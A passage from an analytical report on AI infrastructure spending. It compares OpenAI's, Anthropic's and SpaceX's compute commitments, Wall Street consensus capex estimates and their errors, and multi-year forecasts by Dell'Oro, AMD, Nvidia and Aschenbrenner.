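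A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month gave a higher figure of about $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. That is 43% more than the February figure, although Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the earlier figure may not have included infrastructure. The $856 billion averages $171 billion a year, less than a quarter of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

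OpenAI may lower its near-term plans. After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the November 2026 elections, the company discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's commitments grew throughout 2026. In April it agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, and arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027, according to inter.capital. By November it owed minimum payments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google, whether or not it used their capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the Google figure had been $114.5 billion a week earlier.

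Published totals for Anthropic's planned compute spending come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing and differ widely depending on what they include. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the October version. An amended version a week later gave $895.4 billion. The October version had left that combined total blank, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted rather than from new contracts signed that week.

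Anthropic's latest total for compute commitments is $900.9 billion, extending to 2045. The company has to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The remainder, about half the total, therefore does not affect spending this decade, except where suppliers build early.

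The amount Anthropic has firmly committed to spend is also uncertain. Its stated total of $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). However, $213.8 billion of the stated total depended on contractual conditions or came with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

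Anthropic's suppliers own most of the equipment it uses. Even under Anthropic Direct, its program to rely less on cloud companies, partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computers for $125.2 billion over five years.

Actual spending is still much smaller than these sums. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about three times as much per quarter. In the third quarter, the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. It had plenty of capacity on order but not enough in service. For example, the roughly 400 megawatts it leased in Kentucky will become available across 2027 and 2028.

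### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's laboratory xAI is now part of SpaceX, which owns two large clusters of AI computers called Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX's spending on them is capex in the ordinary sense, but the totals for the four or five hyperscalers exclude it.

SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic. The first contract was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. By October 2026, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX owns the chips, so adding Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX's capex would again count them twice. Parekh (2026) credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

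Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* describes a much larger project, a 10-gigawatt site in Texas that has yet to receive approval and was due for a decision in December 2026. The price works out to $2.4 billion per gigawatt, less than a tenth of the $25 billion to $30 billion that S&P Global cites for a data center, so it presumably leaves out most of the computers.

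### How the announcements compare with company guidance

The cloud companies' guidance was mostly too low. The laboratories' record is mixed, because their contracts, construction and spending totals moved in different directions.

| Announcement | Sum and period | Who pays | Position by late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years; 10 gigawatts by 2029 | Oracle, developers and other partners build; OpenAI pays rent | More than 10 gigawatts under contract; most of Oracle's 6 gigawatts unfinished | Contracts early, construction probably behind an even pace |
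| OpenAI's total, 2025 | $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, no fixed end date | OpenAI and its partners | $600 billion, then $750 billion and $856 billion, all to 2030 | Cut, then partly restored |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $100 billion | Nvidia | $30 billion stake | Cut by 70% |
| Anthropic's commitments | $900.9 billion to 2045 | Anthropic, mostly as rent | $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 | Raised |
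| SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic | Up to $45 billion, later up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Anthropic pays rent; SpaceX owns the chips | SpaceX's AI business profitable | Raised |
| SpaceX's new Texas site | $24 billion for 10 gigawatts | SpaceX | Awaiting approval | Not yet known |

None of these plans can have a final forecast error yet because they run to 2029 or later. The contrast with guidance arises because a cloud company's guidance covers about a year of spending under its own control, while a laboratory's announcement covers many years and depends on partners finding money, power and permits.

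The delays seem to come more from short supply than from weak demand. Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity, and in September 2026 OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute, according to 鲍 and 张. Doubts about funding also contributed somewhat. In November, Oracle felt the need to state publicly that it had raised all the money required for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

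### What the contracts show about future demand

A contract is better evidence of demand when the customer can't easily cancel it. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Public documents don't disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its $730.4 billion in contracts. The first SpaceX contract lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, so only about three months' rent, or less than $4 billion of the $45 billion total, was committed.

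Even a binding contract shows only what a laboratory expects to need. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If that estimate is sound, demand will probably exceed what Anthropic has ordered. OpenAI's plan depends on revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

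The laboratories' contracts also make up much of the cloud companies' backlogs. OpenAI's $300 billion contract is 47% of Oracle's reported $638 billion backlog. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, which would be half of its July 2026 backlog of $496 billion if the backlog included both in full. A large backlog is therefore weak evidence of demand from many customers, and trouble at one laboratory could affect several suppliers.

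Nor can a forecaster add the contracts to the cloud companies' plans, since Amazon's capex projections, for one, already allow for its backlog.

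## Wall Street consensus estimates and their revisions

Brokerage analysts forecast capital spending in the financial models they publish for investors. The hyperscalers spent more than the start-of-year consensus by about 30% in 2024 and about 44% in 2025, and were on course to exceed it by about 40% in 2026. Analysts kept raising their estimates as companies reported results, but the new estimates were usually still too low.

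### How analysts build an estimate

Analysts usually start from the company's guidance when estimating capital spending for the current year. Companies seldom give guidance for later years, so analysts forecast revenue for each line of business and multiply the total by capital intensity, the share of revenue they expect the company to invest. If forecast revenue is $345 billion, raising the assumed capital intensity from 30% to 40% raises the estimate by a third, from $103.5 billion to $138 billion.

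Revenue estimates moved much less than capex estimates. Between January 2025 and January 2026, analysts raised their forecast of Microsoft's AI cloud revenue for the year to June 2026 by 25%, from $18.8 billion to $23.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Over the same period, the consensus for the hyperscalers' 2026 capex rose by about 70%. One Microsoft business can't represent the whole industry, but the difference suggests that analysts mainly underestimated capital intensity, or capex as a share of revenue. In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh put capital intensity in the latest quarter at 45% for Microsoft and 57% for Oracle, levels they described as previously unthinkable.

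Analysts also have to decide how quickly growth will slow. Most models lower a high growth rate over time because a company can't keep increasing the share of revenue it invests. Hyperscaler capex grew by 75% in the third quarter of 2025, and analysts expected growth to slow to 49% in the fourth quarter and 25% by the end of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). By Platformonomics' count, capex at the four largest companies was still growing by 84% in the third quarter of 2026.

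Data firms such as FactSet and Visible Alpha compile the consensus from analysts' forecasts. An old forecast generally stays in the average until the analyst replaces it, so the consensus can lag the news even if every analyst makes sensible revisions when updating a model.

The consensus for Microsoft also tends to leave out finance leases. The April 2026 consensus was that the company's capex would double from $65 billion in fiscal 2025 to $130 billion in fiscal 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft's own total for fiscal 2025, including leases, was about $88 billion.

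### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, consensus estimates implied growth of roughly 20% for the year, and actual growth exceeded 50% both times, as Goldman Sachs found. Growth rates are useful for scoring these forecasts because the same companies appear in both years. The forecast error is then:

forecast error = (1 + actual growth) ÷ (1 + forecast growth) − 1

Vanguard's series shows that spending grew 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The forecast was 20% growth in each year, so spending exceeded it by 30% in 2024 (1.56 ÷ 1.20 − 1) and 44% in 2025 (1.73 ÷ 1.20 − 1).

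The forecast of 20% growth in 2024 implied a clear recovery from 2023, not a slowdown. In Vanguard's series, spending grew by 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, then fell by 3% in 2023, so the forecast was close to the average for those three years. The forecast for 2025 is harder to defend, since it assumed that growth would drop by almost two thirds.

The earliest dollar estimate for 2025, from September 2024, was $253 billion, according to Kindig (2026) in *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*. The estimate rose to $280 billion in early 2025, to between $308 billion and $325 billion by the middle of the year, and to nearly $394 billion by November. The four largest companies spent $410 billion, 62% more than the first estimate, according to Kindig, who runs an investment research firm and owns shares in Nvidia.

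The estimates probably cover a different set of companies. Goldman, which compiled them from FactSet data, usually counts Oracle as a fifth hyperscaler. Its later growth figures imply that the group spent about $412 billion in 2025, which is close to the four companies' cash payments of roughly $380 billion plus Oracle's of about $34 billion. The September 2024 estimate has an error of +63% when measured against $412 billion. Kindig's figure is almost the same because it leaves out Oracle but counts some leases, and these differences happen to cancel out.

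### Estimates for 2026 and 2027

Analysts' first estimate for 2026, also from September 2024, was $284 billion, only 12% more than they then expected for 2025. According to Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, the consensus for 2026 rose from about $314 billion in January 2025 to about $518 billion late that year, an increase of 65%.

In August 2025 analysts still expected spending to grow by less in 2026 than in 2025. *A $400 billion bonanza?* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025) reports their forecasts for the four largest companies as $350 billion in 2025 and $402 billion in 2026. The yearly increase would have fallen from $115 billion to about $50 billion, with $7 billion at Microsoft, $9 billion each at Alphabet and Amazon, and $25 billion at Meta. The midpoints of the companies' October 2026 guidance imply increases of about $52 billion at Microsoft, $108 billion at Alphabet, $92 billion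 at Amazon and $68 billion at Meta. Microsoft's figure includes leases that the analysts probably left out, but differences in definition can't explain errors this large.

The consensus for the wider group rose from $465 billion at the start of third-quarter earnings season in October 2025 to $527 billion by December. During the next earnings season, it rose by $127 billion, from about $540 billion in January 2026 to $667 billion a month later, according to *AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026).

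Company guidance can account for almost all of February's increase. The first guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined midpoint of $505 billion, while analysts had modeled $371 billion, according to Kindig. The $134 billion difference is close to the $127 billion that analysts added to the consensus. Analysts apparently raised their forecasts only enough to match the guidance, although the same three companies had spent 23% more than their first guidance in 2025. By October 2026 the companies' guidance midpoints had risen another 11%, and the February consensus was too low by a similar margin.

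By mid-2026 the estimate was $755 billion, 83% more than in 2025 (Kharkov, 2026, *Brian Sozzi*). In August it was $794 billion in Goldman's data (卜, 2026, *8000亿资本开支不是顶？*). A separate Barron's analysis gave a total of $799 billion for the five companies, with $330 billion spent in the first half and $469 billion expected in the second (Dow Jones, 2026, *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*).

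Part of the last increase may come from a broader definition. A July FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion included finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The $755 billion estimate matches the earlier ones better because its growth rate implies the same $412 billion for 2025, so the table below uses it as a provisional outcome for 2026. If spending reached $794 billion on the same definition, the September 2024 estimate's error would be +180% instead of +166%.

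The estimate for 2027 has risen even faster. *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in January 2026 analysts expected the companies to spend an average of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. That implies between $550 billion and $600 billion for 2027, allowing for rounding. Analysts added $162 billion to the 2027 estimate in the next earnings season, according to *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak* (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

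By June the 2027 estimate was about $920 billion (龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). Analysts still expected growth to drop from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027. In September the estimate was $1.1 trillion, while Goldman's forecast was $1.2 trillion (Eastmoney, 2026, *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元*).

Dow Jones compared analysts' latest estimates for fiscal 2027 with their first ones. The estimates for the five companies had risen by an average of 183%. Alphabet's rose the most, from $82 billion to $301 billion, and Microsoft's the least, by 78%. Analysts had usually started too low before the AI boom as well, but by much less, with an average increase of 33% over the previous decade.

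| Year forecast | Date of estimate | Consensus, billions of dollars | Outcome, billions of dollars | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Start of 2024 | About 185 | 241 | +30% |
| 2025 | September 2024 | 253 | 412 | +63% |
| 2025 | Early 2025 | 280 | 412 | +47% |
| 2025 | Mid-2025 | 308–325 | 412 | +27% to +34% |
| 2025 | November 2025 | 394 | 412 | +5% |
| 2026 | September 2024 | 284 | 755 (provisional) | +166% |
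| 2026 | January 2025 | About 314 | 755 (provisional) | +140% |
| 2026 | October 2025 | 465 | 755 (provisional) | +62% |
| 2026 | December 2025 | 527 | 755 (provisional) | +43% |
| 2026 | January 2026 | 540 | 755 (provisional) | +40% |
| 2026 | February 2026 | 667 | 755 (provisional) | +13% |
| 2026 | August 2026 | 794 | Not yet known | Definition may differ |
| 2027 | January 2026 | About 550–600 | Not yet known | |
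| 2027 | June 2026 | 920 | Not yet known | |
| 2027 | September 2026 | 1,100 | Not yet known | |

The 2024 estimate is 20% above Vanguard's figure for 2023. The early 2025 estimate of $280 billion implies growth slightly below 20%, so its error is a little larger than the +44% calculated from growth rates.

### Why analysts expected a slowdown

In mid-2024 many investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the spending. The best-known collection of these arguments was Goldman Sachs's June report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, which said that technology companies and others planned to spend about $1 trillion on AI in the coming years. Jim Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, argued that AI cost too much for the tasks it could perform, whereas the internet had offered cheaper ways of doing things from the start. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, estimated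 that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years.

Other contributors disagreed, including Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist. He expected a productivity gain of about 9% over the same period, mainly because he thought businesses would automate many more tasks. The contributors therefore disagreed about what AI would be able to do cheaply, and in 2024 nobody could settle that from the companies' accounts.

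The same month, in *AI's $600B Question*, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated how much revenue the spending would require. He started from Nvidia's expected data-center revenue of $150 billion a year and doubled it to $300 billion, because processors made up about half the cost of running a data center and energy, buildings and other equipment the rest. He then doubled it again because the businesses renting the processors would need a gross margin of about 50%. Customers would therefore have to spend $600 billion a year on AI, far more than they were spending at the time.

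These arguments were mainly about profits, but they also imply that spending will slow if boards reach the same conclusion and act on it quickly. Microsoft's two short-lived forecasts of slower capex growth made that seem plausible.

In August 2025, analysts at Roth Capital Partners said that capital intensity and the share of operating cash flow going into capex could both peak in 2026, although they considered the 2026 spending estimates conservative, according to Nguyen and Bary. By February 2026, the consensus implied that capex would take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, according to Cingari. Companies can borrow to spend more, but a forecaster could reasonably expect them to hesitate.

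The companies spent before the revenue arrived. Nguyen and Bary reported that Citi researchers thought few founders or chief executives would risk being overtaken by a new technology to improve margins. A manager who fears losing the whole business can rationally keep spending even when the expected return is poor. The capacity shortage gave most of the companies another reason to build.

The doubts about returns may still prove right. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of very roughly $100 billion a year, well below Cahn's $600 billion, though that excludes AI sales by companies such as Microsoft and Google. In January 2026 Goldman estimated that the hyperscalers would need more than $1 trillion of annual profit to maintain their usual returns, while analysts expected $450 billion for 2026, according to Edwards. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of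 Pennsylvania, thought the concerns were overblown because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth showed that people would pay for AI, according to Dow Jones. Either way, the gap between spending and revenue was a poor guide to spending over the next year or two.

### A test for under-reaction

Forecasters under-react when they change their forecasts too little in response to news. If a forecast uses all the available information, its last revision should not help predict the remaining error. If outcomes regularly exceed estimates that forecasters have already raised, the forecasters should have raised them further.

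Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a test that is now standard in economics. It uses two successive consensus forecasts of the same quantity and fits this equation to many such pairs:

outcome − new forecast = α + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error

The constant α measures the average tendency to forecast too low or too high. The slope β is zero if revisions do not predict later errors, and positive if the consensus under-reacts. For example, with α at zero and β at 1, a revision from $100 billion to $110 billion would predict an outcome of $120 billion.

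The slope also measures how slowly information spreads. In the simplest model, a fixed share of forecasters fail to update each period, and β equals that share divided by the share who do update. If half the analysts keep their old numbers, β is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1.

Analysts appear to have raised their 2026 estimates by too little each time. The consensus rose by $151 billion between January and October 2025 but was still $290 billion below the provisional outcome. It rose by another $62 billion by December, which left it $228 billion too low. After February's increase of $127 billion, it was still $88 billion too low.

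However, fitting the equation to these revisions would be misleading, because the remaining error tends to shrink as the year approaches, whatever the size of the last revision. A line fitted to the 2026 figures slopes downward. A proper test would compare forecasts for many different years, each made equally far in advance. The consensus figures provide only two roughly comparable cases. Analysts raised the 2025 estimate by 11% in the months before early 2025, and the remaining error was +47%. They raised the 2026 estimate by 16% between October and January, and the remaining error was +40%. In both cases an upward revision was followed by a positive error, which is consistent with under-reaction, but two points are too few to establish a slope.

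Forecasters who use all their information should raise their estimates about as often as they lower them. The 2026 estimate rose six times in a row from September 2024 to mid-2026, which would have a probability of 1 in 64 if increases and decreases were equally likely and independent. That figure overstates the evidence of a pattern, because the count of six depends on which estimates happened to be published, and the same demand for AI lay behind most of the revisions.

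Research on other forecasts makes under-reaction plausible. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that it was widespread among professional forecasters in the United States and elsewhere. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that they attributed it to limited information and considered irrationality an unlikely cause. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual forecasters of economic and financial variables typically over-reacted to their own news while the consensus under-reacted. Both can happen because each forecaster sees only part of the news, so the average moves too little even if everyone over-reacts to the part they see.

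Studies of company forecasts are more relevant here. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) cites earlier evidence that forecasts of company earnings under-react. In its own data on sales forecasts, errors also rise with revisions, but only when the revisions are small or moderate. An upward revision of 24% in one earnings season, like that of February 2026, is large by most standards, so the usual finding may not apply to AI capex.

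Analysts may make predictable errors without being careless. Markov and Tamayo (2006), in *Predictability in Financial Analyst Forecast Errors*, argued that the pattern in quarterly earnings errors fits analysts who are learning rationally about a company whose underlying behavior they do not yet know. *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998) could not reject that individual analysts forecast earnings rationally, once its tests allowed for complications such as errors that analysts share. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that efficient forecasters with partial information can produce a consensus that fails a standard efficiency test.

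### What analysts could have known

The forecast errors for the five companies over three years amount to far fewer than 15 independent observations, because the same demand for AI drove spending at all five and their errors are strongly correlated. If the errors of n companies have an average correlation of r, they contain about as much information about the average error as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent companies. With five companies and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, that is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. At that correlation, each year provides little more than one independent observation, and the three years are not fully independent either because they belong to the same boom.

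Analysts also could not see plans that companies had not announced, or perhaps not yet made. Investors were surprised too. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its 2026 guidance in July to as much as $205 billion, according to Dow Jones. In early February, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gave guidance, analysts raised their estimate of Nvidia's revenue for the next fiscal year by more than 27% in a week, according to Kindig. They would presumably have done so earlier if they had known the hyperscalers' plans. Some of the later 2026 increase came from component prices, which the companies themselves had misjudged.

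Past forecast errors, however, were public, so an analyst at the start of 2025 could have raised the consensus by 30%, the size of the previous year's error. That would have cut the 2025 error from +44% to about +11%. Raising the January 2026 consensus by 44%, the 2025 error, would have given about $778 billion, an error of roughly −3%. The correction works well partly because spending kept accelerating, and it would have failed badly in a year when companies cut back.

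Analysts did adjust somewhat. The January 2026 consensus implied growth of about 31% for the year, compared with roughly 20% at the start of each of the previous two years. Markov and Tamayo's explanation would predict this gradual adjustment. Chalfin and Pugh forecast slightly higher growth, 36%, in November 2025, but they too expected a sharp slowdown from 2025.

Goldman's strategists came closest by treating the consensus as biased. In December 2025, they suggested that 2026 spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus by as much as $200 billion, citing two years of low consensus estimates and the size of earlier technology booms. The resulting $727 billion is within 4% of the provisional outcome, but it was the top of their range. In February 2026, their upside case was still only $700 billion to $725 billion, according to Cingari.

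## Multi-year forecasts by industry researchers, chip makers and AI scenario writers

Most forecasters who looked two or more years ahead also underestimated AI spending. In February 2025, the market research firm Dell'Oro Group expected worldwide data-center capex to pass $1 trillion in 2029. A year later, it moved that date up to 2026. Chip makers, which profit from high forecasts, came closer. In the essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) also came closer, forecasting about $500 billion of worldwide AI investment in 2026.

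Most of these forecasts can only be scored provisionally, because few of their target years have arrived. They also measure different things. Dell'Oro counts all data-center spending, AMD counts spending on chips, and Aschenbrenner counts AI investment of every kind.

### Industry researchers

Dell'Oro forecasts spending five years ahead by adding up estimates for each customer group, from the largest cloud companies to ordinary businesses. In February 2023 it expected spending of $400 billion in 2027, according to Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2023). Later that year it raised the figure to more than $500 billion, as Data Center Dynamics reported, but expected growth to slow first while companies absorbed earlier purchases. Growth did slow, with hyperscaler spending flat in 2023, but the long-range forecast was much too low. Worldwide spending passed the original 2027 forecast three years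 early, reaching $430 billion in 2024, according to Gixtools' *Data center spending to top $1 trillion by 2029*.

Dell'Oro then forecast that data-center spending would grow 18% a year in *AI is the Catalyst for Data Center Spending* (2024), and seven months later raised the rate to 24% in *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* (2024). Over five years, 18% growth multiplies spending by 2.3 and 24% growth by 2.9. Dell'Oro next forecast $1 trillion of spending for 2029 in *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025), and in August 2025 raised that to $1.2 trillion in *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025).

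| Date of Dell'Oro's forecast | Worldwide data-center capex | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | Passed in 2024 |
| Mid-2023 | More than $500 billion in 2027 | Passed in 2025 |
| January 2024 | Growth of 18% a year for five years | Growth of 57% in 2025 |
| August 2024 | Growth of 24% a year to 2028 | Growth of 57% in 2025 |
| February 2025 | More than $1 trillion in 2029 | Dell'Oro expects it in 2026 |
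| August 2025 | $1.2 trillion in 2029 | Not yet known |
| January 2026 | $1.7 trillion in 2030 | Replaced by a higher forecast |
| August 2026 | More than $3 trillion in 2030 | Not yet known |

The February 2025 forecast can be roughly checked before 2029. Gixtools gives its exact figure for that year as $1.1 trillion. Reaching that from $430 billion in 2024 takes growth of about 21% a year, which implies roughly $520 billion in 2025 and $630 billion in 2026. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026) reports that spending grew by 57% in 2025, which put it about 30% above that path. The same release forecast more than $1 trillion for 2026, which would be at least 60% above the path. Dell'Oro may not have forecast such steady growth, but its yearly figures would have had to be very uneven to change these results much.

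The forecast missed partly because Dell'Oro underestimated the share of data-center budgets that would go to AI. In January 2024 it expected AI servers to make up about a quarter of spending. A year later it thought businesses would raise their share from 35% to only 41% by 2029. By early 2026 it expected AI servers to account for about two thirds of infrastructure spending by 2030, according to Fibre Systems' *Data centre capex to hit $1.7tn by 2030*.

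Dell'Oro also kept expecting a slowdown. In January 2026 it forecast that spending would grow from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, or only about 14% a year. Seven months later it nearly doubled the 2030 figure. In *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026), Dell'Oro's Baron Fung attributed the change to higher company guidance, larger projections of data-center power capacity, and higher commodity costs. Dell'Oro had also raised its 2026 outlook in June, partly because of component costs, according to *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026). If Dell'Oro bases the early years of its forecasts on company guidance, it repeats the companies' underestimates and then adds a slowdown.

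S&P Global's technology research arm, 451 Research, measures suppliers' sales instead of customers' spending. It interviewed 163 vendors, modeled their finances and checked the result against surveys of buyers. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts sales of AI hardware, software and rented accelerator capacity at $337 billion in 2025 and forecasts $1.2 trillion in 2030. Sales over the six years total $4.8 trillion, 25% more than 451 Research had previously forecast. The earlier forecast relied on vendors' financial guidance, which the leading vendors consistently exceeded.

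The upgraded forecast still includes a sharp slowdown. Sales exceed $1 trillion in 2029 and reach $1.2 trillion in 2030, so growth in the final year is less than 20%. Early data for 2026 show strong sales. Servers with graphics processors, the most common AI chips, brought in $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Four such quarters would total about $350 billion, more than 451 Research counted for the whole AI infrastructure market in 2025.

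In April 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that meeting the world's projected demand for computing capacity would require $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, including $5.2 trillion for AI. Its scenarios for AI ranged from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. These totals cover several years, so they are not comparable with Dell'Oro's annual figures.

McKinsey's central estimate of $5.2 trillion now looks low. Goldman Sachs's broad estimate of AI investment in 2026 is about $1 trillion. Spending at that level from 2026 through 2030 would total $5 trillion, before counting 2025, so McKinsey's figure would require almost no growth after 2026. Goldman Sachs also has a lower 2026 estimate of $765 billion, based on analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data-center revenue and the buildings, power and other equipment the chips would need. From that base, spending would have to grow by about 15%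 a year for the 2026–2030 total to reach $5.2 trillion.

### Chip makers

AMD competes with Nvidia to sell accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. In June 2023 it expected the accelerator market to exceed $150 billion in 2027. Six months later it raised its 2027 forecast to $400 billion, and in October 2024 it forecast $500 billion for 2028. In November 2025 it forecast $1 trillion by 2030, but that figure covers all data-center computing chips, including ordinary processors and networking, so part of the increase comes from a broader definition.

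AMD's original estimate for 2027 was clearly too low. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers alone were $48.7 billion in the quarter to June 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Chart*. At that rate, they would total about $195 billion a year, already 30% above AMD's estimate, which covered all suppliers and customers.

AMD's forecast of a $400 billion accelerator market in 2027 seemed extravagant when it was made. AMD put the market at $45 billion in 2023, so growth at a steady rate would bring it to about $230 billion in 2026. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers account for most of that, without counting its other customers, Google's and Amazon's own chips, or AMD's sales. SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue* (2026) reported that increase for the second quarter of 2026. Aschenbrenner calculated that $400 billion of accelerators implied more than $700 billion of total AI spending.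 Both Goldman estimates exceed that total in 2026, a year earlier than AMD's forecast implied.

In August 2025 Nvidia forecast $3 trillion to $4 trillion of total AI infrastructure spending by the end of the decade, without making clear whether it meant a yearly rate or a sum over several years. In November 2025 it described the figure as annual. At the 2026 rate in Goldman's broad estimate, spending would add up to $3 trillion in about three years, but it would have to triple by 2030 to reach $3 trillion a year.

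AMD and Nvidia both gain when others believe their forecasts, because the expectation of a large market supports their share prices and encourages their suppliers to build factories. They also have better information than most forecasters, because customers order chips months before the spending appears in anyone's accounts. So far that information seems to have influenced their forecasts more than the incentive to exaggerate has, although the 2030 forecasts cannot be checked yet.

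Forecasters that don't sell chips have since raised their forecasts to similar levels. In August 2026, Dell'Oro's forecast for all data-center capex in 2030 reached the bottom of Nvidia's range. Dell'Oro also expects sales of data-center chips and components to reach $1.8 trillion in 2030, according to *Data Center IT Semiconductors and Components Market to Surpass $1.8 Trillion*. This is well above AMD's $1 trillion, although Dell'Oro's figure includes memory and storage. It is also slightly more than Dell'Oro forecast in January for all data-center capex in 2030.

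A chip maker can forecast total spending correctly and still be wrong about its own sales, because its share of that spending can change. Chen found that Nvidia received 26.8% of what the five largest cloud companies spent on property and equipment in the June 2026 quarter, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay in June 2024 and later started an investment fund based on similar ideas. The essay argues that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that companies would spend trillions of dollars in the process. Its table of yearly investment includes the electricity and chips that the spending would require. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

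| Year | AI investment worldwide | Power, compared with US electricity production | Chips, compared with TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | About $500 billion | 5% | About 25% |
| 2028 | About $2 trillion | 20% | About 100% |
| 2030 | About $8 trillion | 100% | Four times as much |

Aschenbrenner started his forecast from Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was approaching $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. Close to half of data-center spending goes on things other than chips, so he put total AI investment in 2024 at $100 billion to $200 billion. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about threefold a year, and he guessed that total investment would grow more slowly, doubling each year.

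His table lists $500 billion for 2026, slightly less than the $600 billion that doubling $150 billion twice would give. After 2026 the figures double every year, reaching the $1 trillion he expected in 2027.

The 2026 forecast was too low. Goldman's lower estimate of spending exceeds it by 53%, and its broad estimate exceeds it by 100%. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce puts 2026 capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies at $957 billion. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, but even if AI accounts for only three quarters of it, AI spending exceeds the forecast by 44%.

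Aschenbrenner expected Nvidia's revenue in 2025 to exceed $200 billion, while he thought Wall Street analysts expected about $120 billion to $130 billion. Nvidia's revenue did exceed $200 billion in its fiscal year to January 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025.

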